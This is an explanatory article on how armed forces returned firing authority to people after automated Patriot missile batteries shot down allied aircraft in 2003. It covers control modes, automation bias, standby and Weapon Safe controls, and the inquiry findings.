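# Rollbacks of automated engagement authority after fratricide and accidents

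## What engagement authority is and how it is taken back

Some weapons can find a target and fire at it without a person giving the order. Most of them are defensive, protecting ships, air bases and cities against missiles and aircraft that come in too fast or in too great a number for a crew to handle one at a time. The best documented is the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system that entered service in 1984. Some naval guns and missile systems work similarly, as do landmines in a cruder way. When such a weapon hits the wrong target, the armed force that operates it sometimes makes a rollback, which is a change, made after a weapon is in use, that returns to a person a firing decision the machine had been making or was allowed to make. Patriot went through several rollbacks after its batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

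A rollback transfers engagement authority, the right to decide that a weapon fires at a particular target. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence assigns this authority to the joint force commander, who commands all the services in a theatre and may delegate it. An area air defence commander, normally the officer who also runs the air campaign, exercises it day to day. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, that officer holds separate powers to identify a contact, to commit forces against it and to engage it. Army officers therefore command the Patriot batteries but fire them under another commander's rules. Both services prefer to delegate engagement authority to the lowest practical level, so a rollback goes against that preference.

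Authority can also pass from a crew to its machine. That takes no more than the turn of a switch.

### One engagement, step by step

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where the crew sits, and a set of launchers. The radar sweeps a sector of sky and detects an object. The computer in the control station links the object's successive positions into a track, the system's record of that object's position, speed and assigned identity. Two easily confused judgements follow. Classification determines what kind of object it is, such as a fighter, cruise missile or ballistic missile. Identification determines whose it is, and in Patriot the result is unknown, friendly or hostile, according to the U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Reference Handbook* (2000).

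American rules generally let crews treat anything on a ballistic path as hostile, because ballistic missiles have a distinct flight profile. If the software misclassifies a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, the crew may fire on it without anyone identifying whose it is.

One of the main tools for identifying aircraft is IFF (identification friend or foe). The battery sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with the right code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study written for Congress after the 1991 Gulf War, concludes that IFF sorts targets into friends and unknowns, and that another method has to identify the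 enemies among the unknowns.

The computer then predicts where the track is heading and when it will arrive, and matches a launcher to it. Either a person or the computer decides to fire. The launch command travels to the launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio, the radar picks up the outgoing missile, and the control station steers it towards the target until the missile's own seeker takes over.

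A crew can still intervene. Under the Army's 2020 manual, "hold fire" means stopping missiles already in flight if technically possible, whereas "cease engagement" lets them continue to the target. A third order, "engage hold", blocks automatic fire at one chosen track while the system stays in automatic mode for everything else.

The control mode determines how much of this work a person does. The table gives the general pattern, but individual systems vary. Patriot, for instance, has only semi-automatic and automatic modes for firing, though its crew can separately set identification to manual.

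| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Operator picks out the object on the display and follows it | Radar and computer do it; operator watches | Radar and computer do it; operator watches |
| Classify and identify | Operator judges type and allegiance from speed, height, IFF and reports | Computer proposes; operator can check and correct | Computer's answer stands unless the operator corrects it in time |
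| Decide | Operator or headquarters orders the shot | System proposes the shot and waits for consent | System shoots unless the operator stops it |
| Fire | Operator selects a launcher and fires | Computer selects a launcher and fires on consent | Computer selects a launcher and fires |
| Abort | Operator may stop the missile in flight, if the weapon allows | The same | The same, and this may be the operator's first real involvement |

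The decisive difference between the last two columns lies in the "decide" row. If the operator does nothing, a semi-automatic system holds its fire and an automatic one shoots. (American manuals also speak of "autonomous operations", which means something else: a unit that has lost all contact with headquarters and fires on its own commander's responsibility.)

### Why crews turn to automatic mode

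Patriot's automatic mode ended up doing a different job from the one it was designed for. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the designers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had followed Patriot since the late 1970s. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode at all.

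Ballistic missiles changed that. In the Gulf War of 1991 Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scuds, and Hawley judges that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. Saturation attacks also push crews towards automation, because they send more missiles or drones than a crew can handle one by one. In its manual, the Army expects enemies to go further, with ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones arriving almost together from different directions and heights. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary in such an attack. He objects that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it, and that the Army used it in lower, more crowded air than Safeguard's, where the software was more likely to mistake one thing for another.

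A consent button does not guarantee a human decision, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as the situation requires. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation. They cite a review which found that people make more such errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A long run of good performance therefore prepares operators poorly for a failure. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Army investigators blamed the 2003 shootdowns partly on a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated,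 whatever mode it is in.

The bias is not equally strong in everyone. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a target identification task, offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to the bias than comparable members of the public. That is mildly encouraging, but they were taking a survey with a median length of 12 minutes for a little course credit, in conditions very different from those in a control station with a missile inbound. People also make the opposite error and reject a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode a correct identification.

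### Two errors and the price of caution

An air defence crew can mistakenly fire at a friend or a neutral, which is fratricide when the victim belongs to its own or an allied force. It can also fail to fire at an enemy, as the crew of the frigate USS Stark did in 1987 before Iraqi missiles struck the ship. Unless the crew gets better information, a setting that makes one mistake rarer will usually make the other more common.

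A commander can take back some engagement authority from software by raising its firing threshold or by requiring an operator to approve each shot. In an invented example, a battery tracks 90 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles in a day, and its software scores how hostile each track looks. In automatic mode, with the firing threshold at 60, the battery engages nine missiles and three friendly aircraft. Raising the threshold to 80 cuts this to six missiles and one aircraft, which protects two aircraft but lets three more missiles through. If the commander instead keeps the threshold at 60 and switches to semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each of the 12 shots, which takes 15 seconds per shot. This works well when the shots are spread over a day. The operator, who can telephone the airbase, refuses two of the three wrong shots and mistakenly refuses one of the nine right ones,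 so the battery engages eight missiles and one aircraft. But if the enemy launches all its missiles at once and all 12 decisions are needed within a minute, the operator can review only four, so at least six of the ten missiles arrive unopposed.

On the quiet day, requiring the operator's consent worked better than a stricter threshold because the operator had information the software lacked. That information helped little in the raid because there was no time to use it.

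The Office of Technology Assessment drew the same trade-off as a curve. As measures against fratricide become stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest somewhere between no precautions and very strict ones. The curve is schematic and can't be used to find that point in a particular war. The study also describes how rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire, vary with the stakes. A single aircraft that reaches a carrier can do enormous damage, so in wartime the US Navy assumes that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show otherwise. Fighters that defend a wide area in several layers can let an unknown aircraft pass because the next layer can still engage it. A battery under attack from an anti-radiation missile, which homes on its radar, is in a situation more like the carrier's, so its crew has strong reason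 to shoot early.

The enemy's strength matters as much as what the crew is guarding. In 1991 American control of the air was so complete that commanders could impose very restrictive rules of engagement, and the Office of Technology Assessment counted no aircraft lost to friendly fire. Critics alleged that these rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down a US Navy jet. The Pentagon was not certain, but believed a surface-to-air missile was responsible. Against a stronger air force, such rules would have done more harm, and that harm would have been harder to dispute. Restrictions on automatic fire will probably also come under the most strain against a strong air force.

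### Four ways to take authority back

Rollbacks take four forms.

- A change of mode or switch setting. After the Tornado's loss, American commanders had Patriot units drop their launchers to standby, a state in which missiles cannot fire until the crew returns the launcher to ready.
- A move of authority to a higher headquarters. After the F-18's loss, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific authorisation.
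- A consent step in software or hardware. Weapon Safe, a control that Patriot gained after 2003, makes the system wait for the operator's explicit consent before it engages a track.
- Withdrawal or prohibition of the weapon. Most states have renounced anti-personnel mines under a treaty of 1997.

Ways of taking back engagement authority differ in how easily someone can undo them. A crew can flip a switch back in a second, in the middle of a fight and perhaps without telling anyone. Authority that has moved to a headquarters returns only when the headquarters releases it, though a commander can do that with one order on the first night of a new war. A consent step in the software tends to remain after the people who asked for it have left, unless it comes with a way to turn it off. A government that wants to leave a treaty has to announce it publicly.

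Many responses to an accident are not rollbacks, because they don't change what the machine may do when the operator does nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment found that fratricide is usually the last link in a chain of errors in navigation, communication, planning and identification, and that fixing any one of them can prevent it. In one computer simulation of land combat that the study cites, either perfect IFF or perfect knowledge of where everyone was eliminated fratricide. Better IFF, clearer displays and longer training may save more lives than a consent button. After 2003 the Army trained Patriot operators on incidents like the shootdowns and taught them to question the system's classifications, though Hawley complains that it did not make the training substantially longer.

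Tightening the software's criteria for a hostile track is a rollback only if the tracks that no longer qualify now go to an operator for a decision. If the system ignores them, it engages less readily, but no person has gained any authority.

### The questions, and the gaps in the record

To judge whether an accident really limited a machine's authority, one needs to know what the machine was allowed to do beforehand, what went wrong, what authority was taken back and by whom, how long the restriction lasted, and what ended it. Public information on these points is uneven because armed forces classify much of the most important detail, including the exact rules of engagement, the software's criteria for a hostile track, and the settings crews use in a given week.

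The accidents that become public are also not a random sample. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in 1991, or 24 per cent, while military writers had long used a figure of 2 per cent for earlier wars. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the old figure was much too low and that 15 to 20 per cent may be normal. Better evidence explained part of the difference. Only American tanks in that war fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a detectable trace on whatever they hit, so nobody could blame the enemy for those deaths.

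Automated weapons are open to the same distortion. The loss of an allied jet and its crew leads to an inquiry, often a published one, but a near miss usually doesn't. Hawley knew of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 only as anecdotes, and he reports that errors like those of 2003 still turned up in later tests of the system's software. Similarly, an armed force that has killed an ally has reason to announce that it has tightened its rules, but much less reason to announce some years later that it has loosened them. Evidence of how long a rollback lasted is therefore usually thinner than evidence that it happened.

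## How Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003

### From Safeguard to the Scuds

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode had come from Safeguard, a system the Army deployed only briefly. A person did little more than give Safeguard the go-ahead, and its computer ran the rest of the battle. Hawley thinks this suited a nuclear war, in which commanders would have tolerated mistakes that they could not accept anywhere else.

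Patriot inherited the automatic mode because it was available and because a few Cold War emergencies might have called for it. During Patriot's development, some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal mode. Development studies that Hawley took part in suggested that it should not be the normal mode for combat against ordinary aircraft. The software was "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

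By the end of the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had abandoned its early guidance against automatic mode. Upgrades that began in 1988 had given Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and crews switched to automatic to use it. The Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it engaged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, and later cut the claim to 24. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied video of 28 engagements and found no destroyed warhead. A congressional study found between zero and four well-supported intercepts. Hawley traces the Army's reliance on automatic mode to its self-congratulation after the war, so part of the Army's trust in the mode was based on a success that may not have happened.

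In 1992 Hawley was working on command-and-control automation at Fort Bliss, Texas, home of the Army's air defence school. He concluded from the research on people and automated machines that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. He then made the case in a paper, "The Human Side of Automation", but it stayed unpublished, the project ended late that year and he moved on to other work. Meanwhile, the Army shortened training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. Twelve years later Hawley gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns. A few days afterwards he saw a copy on the desk of one of the inquiry's technical specialists, who told him that it had "predicted everything". The Army Research Laboratory published a version in 2005.

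That account comes from Hawley alone, but others had seen warning signs too. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of the Army's own operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks, and that the software upgrades and crew training took little account of the results. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of operational testing, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* that joint tests in the early 1990s had already exposed communications problems in telling friend from foe. Hawley also limits his forecast, writing that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce, but not how many or when.

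### Ghost missiles before the invasion

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Iraq flew no aircraft during the war, so any plane a battery shot at would be friendly.

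Before the war started, the batteries were already showing missiles that did not exist. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes what he saw as a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Operators were following what looked like an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. Soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. One officer reported the false tracks to higher command every day, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion, but an internal Army report that Riggs quotes concluded that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

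### The Tornado, 23 March

At 02:48 local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London, so sources give both dates), two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

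The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot's software recognises an anti-radiation missile partly by its flight profile and partly by its failure to answer an IFF query. The stored criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base fitted them. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis (McCarthy, 2013), includes a timeline of both the aircraft and the battery, in which the misclassification comes only after the descent begins. The display showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The jet did not answer the IFF query, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

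IFF failed on both the aircraft and the Patriot battery. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so the crew also lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where. The Board listed the missing codes and the battery's isolation among its eight contributory factors.

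The Board also rejected early rumours that blamed the aircrew. Riggs was told that other Patriot units had heard the two dead men were at fault. The Board concluded that the navigator had not switched off the IFF, by accident or on purpose, although news reports said the crew had failed to turn it on. According to the Board, the jet followed the published speed and height procedures, but the people who wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Government Executive reported instead that the jet had apparently missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft.

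The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile and had about one minute to decide whether to engage. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley, who read documents from the classified inquiries, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. He also blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". None of these sources states which mode this battery was in.

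The battery may have been in semi-automatic mode, with the crew consenting to a shot the software proposed, or in automatic mode, in which case the crew had that minute to stop it. The Ministry's wording favours semi-automatic mode, since "launched" would be an odd word for a crew that merely failed to intervene. Hawley's account of the later F/A-18 shootdown also favours it. He places the batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could set automatic fire for ballistic missiles alone, and the Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile. But this is an inference, and the Ministry published only a non-technical summary. It is established that the software misclassified the aircraft, that the crew had at least some seconds to question it and did not, and that they broke no rule. If they did consent to the shot, requiring consent was not enough to save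 the Tornado.

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot, who was hunting Iraqi air defences, fired a radar-homing missile and damaged the Patriot's radar. Nobody was hurt. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) and Government Executive report that the crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic, and StrategyPage adds that they were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. The Defense Science Board confirms that an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. It does not confirm the detail about the crew, which comes from these brief press reports.

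The reports don't establish whether the battery would have fired. They also don't explain why the radar's software classified the F-16 as an enemy, or mention any fault in the aircraft's IFF. If the crew really were in a shelter, the system alone held engagement authority for those minutes, and nobody could have stopped it from firing. Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, the F-16 pilot mistook a friendly radar signal for a hostile one and had to act before he could check.

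### Launchers in standby

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode, apparently to get a "second look" before anything fired. How widely the order applied is unclear. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls it standard practice in some Patriot units after the shootdowns. StrategyPage describes the launcher in the F-16 incident as also on automatic, which suggests that the order had not reached that battery a day later.

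The order was appealing because Patriot could keep detecting and sorting tracks at full speed, while no missile could launch until somebody acted. But it blocked only the last step of an engagement and did not change the step before it, the decision to fire. The table shows the consequence.

| Mode | Launchers at ready | Launchers in standby, then an order brings them to ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | A missile leaves only when the operator consents to that shot | Launchers come up, and the operator still has to consent |
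| Automatic | A missile leaves unless the operator stops it | Launchers come up, and the first available one fires at a track that already qualifies |

Under the conditions in the bottom right-hand cell, an order to get ready is also an order to shoot. The batteries had been operating under those conditions for about ten days when a false missile track appeared near Karbala.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

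Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. A battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's control centre, the Information and Coordination Central, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that these matching reports made everyone involved "increasingly confident".

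That confidence was misplaced, because the reports were not independent. Two observers that each err once in a thousand cases for unrelated reasons will both err on the same case about once in a million, but if the same fault misleads both, the second report adds almost no evidence. These batteries used the same kind of radar and the same software, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars.

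Riggs's unnamed sources say that the display of the second battery, Echo, showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director, an officer at the control centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for a shot. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot it in the rush, and two missiles launched. The crew could have opened a panel showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone did.

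The Washington Post reports that the order was to launch two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate. Other reporting fits Hawley's version better. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles then launched, in breach of the proper procedures for obtaining that status. Riggs also describes an automated launch set off by an order to bring the launchers up.

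The sequence, then, ran as follows:

1. The software classified a false track as a ballistic missile and, in automatic mode, needed nobody's consent to engage it.
2. Only the standby setting held the missiles back.
3. The tactical director had seconds to act. Bringing the launchers up early looked like the cautious choice, because it would save time if the threat proved real.
4. The order reached the launchers, and nothing else stood between the track and a shot. The second look was over before it had begun.
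5. A person could still have aborted the missiles in flight, but the crew believed that they were hitting an Iraqi missile.

Standby probably did not make the shot more likely than no restriction would have. In automatic mode with launchers at ready, the same false track would presumably have drawn a missile without an order from anyone. The failure was that commanders believed they had put a person back in charge of firing, when a routine order to bring launchers to ready was now enough to cause a launch. The control centre gave that order, but the automatic mode that turned it into a launch was set in the batteries. Semi-automatic mode with launchers at ready would have given commanders the second look they wanted, because the operator would have had to approve a shot at a specific track.

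The reason the missiles hit White's aircraft is less certain. Central Command found that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that the battery fired at a false track. In his account, the PAC-3, a newer Patriot interceptor that destroys its target by direct collision, switched on its own seeker as it neared the false track and locked onto an F/A-18 that happened to be there. IFF matters much less in this version, because the battery was shooting at a point where no aircraft was supposed to be. Neither Hawley nor the press accounts of Central Command's findings mention a transponder fault on White's jet. The question will probably stay open, since Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

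About 100 miles further south that night, according to Riggs's sources, another battery's system reclassified the other F/A-18 from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the front and had more time, so they examined the flight data first, which saved the aircraft. The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery had no contact with the control centre. The crew had authority to shoot but held fire because they no longer trusted the system.

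The standby arrangement lasted about ten days, until the tactical director undid it with one sentence. After White's death, the Air Force took over the authority to fire, and the Army later replaced standby with Weapon Safe.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board noted that the two shootdowns occurred during a 30-day period in which Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The deployment included as many as 62 fire units (a fire unit is one battery with its radar), 40 of them American and 22 from four allied countries. The U.S. Army counts 41 American and 13 coalition batteries.

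Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Dividing 41,000 by nine gives about 4,560. In such a war even a very small chance of mistaking a friend for an enemy can make a large share of the shots wrong. Suppose that the batteries engage all nine real missiles and that each friendly flight has some small chance, *e*, of drawing a shot. They will then fire at about 41,000 × *e* friendly aircraft, and the share of wrong engagements is roughly

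41,000*e* / (41,000*e* + 9).

| Chance that a friendly flight draws a shot | Expected wrong engagements | Share of all engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the actual outcome) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.5% |

Patriot shot at only one friendly flight in 20,500, but two of its eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The error rate looks even smaller when each battery is counted separately. If all 62 batteries had tracked every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and two shootdowns would mean one error in more than a million. No aircraft passed within range of every battery, so 2.5 million is an upper limit, but the Board also spoke of possible observations "in the millions".

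Because there were only two events, a true error rate several times higher or lower would fit the record almost as well. The calculation also counts every wrong shot as a misidentified aircraft. If interference created the track near Karbala, as Hawley argues, the risk depended at least as much on how many radars were operating close together as on how many aircraft were flying.

The same calculation explains why automatic mode could look sensible to its designers. With 900 incoming missiles instead of nine, and the same flights and error rate, the share of wrong engagements would fall from 18 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic protocol and a crew trained to trust the software, but it judged both a poor match for Iraq in 2003. It also called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles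 caused damage or loss of life. It counted eight of the engagements as certain successes and the ninth as probable.

The odds were even worse for the shot that killed Main and Williams. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the only supposed anti-radiation missile that a Patriot battery engaged in the war was the Tornado. The RAF's Board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In effect, it wanted the software to account for how rare anti-radiation missiles were.

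### Machine, training and command

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defence commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory for a separate assessment. He asked how to stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Other inquiries had already covered the details of the two shootdowns, so he wanted to know how the Army had reached the point where they were almost inevitable. Hawley's team read inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. They traced the shootdowns to what they called undisciplined automation, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator without checking whether a person can do it.

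Their findings and those of the Defense Science Board and the RAF's Board fall into three groups. The first concerns the machine. Patriot's software misclassified tracks, its automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene, and the Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the IFF problem. It also found that the links between Patriot and other air defence systems were too weak to give a battery a shared picture of the sky, which could leave it "very much alone".

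Poor training led crews to fire on the software's errors. The Army's own inquiry criticised the rote drills and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The RAF's Board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", but that training had taught them to recognise generic threats and trust the system, not to spot false alarms. According to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, officers' skills at tracking aircraft had withered during twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The laboratory also faulted the Army for routinely putting inexperienced people in key positions in the control stations.

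Other failures were command failures that software would not have fixed. Commanders let a battery operate without its communications equipment, approved return routes without accounting for the reach of Patriot's missiles, and wrote self-defence rules that the RAF's Board considered too weak to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. Reports of false tracks did not reach the other units that needed them, and Riggs found that no one had warned the aircrews either. The standby order was also a command failure.

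None of the inquiries determined how much each group contributed, and the Defense Science Board cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. The inquiries' agreement is also weaker evidence than independent findings would be, because they all worked partly from the same material. The laboratory drew on the Army's inquiry documents, and the Defense Science Board heard briefings from the Army and Air Force investigators. Hawley had also held his view of automatic mode since 1992. Still, the recommendations were similar. The laboratory wanted soldiers to make the final firing decisions and wanted crews with far more expertise. The Defense Science Board asked for a repaired IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over the battery.

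An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, concluding that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missiles, but Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the board's recommendation was an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

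## The limits placed on Patriot after 2003 and how long they lasted

### The Air Force takes back permission to fire

After the loss of Nathan White's F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing unless its controlling authority specifically authorised it. Hawley writes that the ban applied even in self-defence, the ground on which a crew had fired at the Tornado. Hawley doesn't date the order. According to Riggs's sources, one crew still had authority to shoot the day after White's death, so the order may have taken a while to reach every battery.

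For aircraft this was a sensible rule. Iraq was flying none, and the Air Force knew better than any battery where its own were. Ballistic missiles were harder because they leave very little time to decide. Ignoring air resistance, a missile fired from 150 kilometres away is in the air for about three minutes. The radar sees it for only part of that time, and the interceptor needs some of what remains to reach it. Commanders in 2003 also wanted to hit Iraqi missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads, according to the Defense Science Board, and a higher intercept requires an earlier shot.

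Suppose, with invented figures, that a battery's radar detects a missile 90 seconds before impact. The computer takes 15 seconds to form and classify a track, and the interceptor has to launch at least 35 seconds before impact, so 40 seconds remain for the decision. The battery calls its battalion, the battalion calls the Air Force controller, and the controller's answer comes back by the same route. If each of the four calls takes eight seconds and the controller takes ten to decide, permission arrives after 42 seconds, two seconds too late. If each call takes five seconds, there are ten seconds to spare, but a second missile that needs its own decision would use them up.

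The controller would also have had less to contribute than he would with an aircraft. Unless another sensor covered the same airspace, he would have been judging the battery's own data, sent over links that the Board found weak.

Hawley concludes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. This did no harm because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at in that war, which he attributes to luck. The order's benefit is just as hard to measure. No Patriot launched again, but the one crew known to have faced a screen full of false missiles after White's death held fire because it distrusted the system, not because of the order.

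In January 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. The Air Force probably delegated that authority in advance when it expected a missile attack, because by Hawley's own reasoning, requiring a telephone call before every launch would have made American Patriots nearly useless against ballistic missiles for fourteen years. Under the Army's 2020 field manual, the air defence commander holds engagement authority and may delegate it, so part of what Hawley describes is the normal American arrangement. He does not say whether the ban on firing in self-defence, the harsher part of the 2003 order, was still in force.

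Patriot crews seem to have kept consulting their superiors for some time. In an undated article by AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, a corporal in a Patriot crew says that higher echelons tell the crew what is and is not a threat. He adds that this contact helps prevent engagements of friendly aircraft or "spurious tracks", the two errors of 2003.

### Weapon Safe

The Army also needed a better safeguard than keeping launchers on standby, because an order to ready them had caused a launch that nobody had approved.

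Weapon Safe moved the brake from the launcher to the decision. Hawley, in his 2011 article for the Armed Forces Journal, writes that it had the same operational effect as standby without the downside, because operators have to consent explicitly to the engagement of a track. In an engagement under Weapon Safe:

1. The radar and computer detect an object, classify it and prepare a shot.
2. The system waits. The launchers can presumably stay at ready, so the crew loses no time in bringing them up.
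3. An operator consents to the engagement of that track, and only then does a missile leave.

Under these conditions, the order "Bring your launchers to ready" on 2 April 2003 would have readied the launchers, as the tactical director wanted, without causing a launch. Hawley calls the control "a step back from fully automated engagement operations", because the system no longer launches if the crew does nothing.

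Patriot's semi-automatic mode already waited for consent, and Hawley's 2017 account suggests why the Army did not simply order crews to use it. He holds that a ballistic missile engagement needs more help from the computer than that mode provides. Weapon Safe appears to keep that help up to the moment of firing and then leave the last step to a person, though Hawley does not describe its workings in that much detail.

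The control might not have saved White, because two batteries reported the same missile and an operator asked to consent might well have done so. Weapon Safe prevents unintended launches, but it does much less to prevent a launch that a crew orders because it believes a wrong display. Hawley sets a stricter standard than operator consent in his 2007 review of the programme, where he writes that uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation does not count as effective human control.

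Weapon Safe was still more definite than the existing rule. Hawley wrote in 2017 that American air defence systems had operated for roughly twenty years under a legal requirement of "positive human control", similar to the Pentagon's later policy on autonomous weapons. Nobody had ever clearly defined the phrase, and in his experience officials were satisfied if there was a "warm body" at the control station.

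Weapon Safe's date of introduction is uncertain. It existed by February 2011, and Hawley describes it as part of a five-year effort that followed his team's October 2004 report, which puts it somewhere between late 2004 and about 2010. His 2007 review does not mention it, a weak hint that it came late in that period. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) publishes yearly summaries of how weapons perform in testing. Its *Patriot* summaries for fiscal years 2013 and 2016 and its *PAC-3* summaries for 2018 and 2020 do not mention Weapon Safe, but they leave most detail to secret reports, so the omission does not show that the Army removed it.

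Hawley also does not explain how often crews use it or who may turn it off. He compares it to standby, which some units adopted as a practice, so it is probably a setting that a unit can turn on and off. If so, a crew under mass attack would have a strong reason to turn it off. Ukraine's Patriot crews have faced that pressure since 2023.

### What the Defense Science Board asked for

The Defense Science Board asked for a change in the whole way crews operated Patriot, with new software, displays and training to give operators more oversight of "major system actions". The full report is secret, but Hawley's 2007 review quotes two unclassified passages, in which the Board asks for "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" and for training on confusing scenarios "that contain unbriefed surprises".

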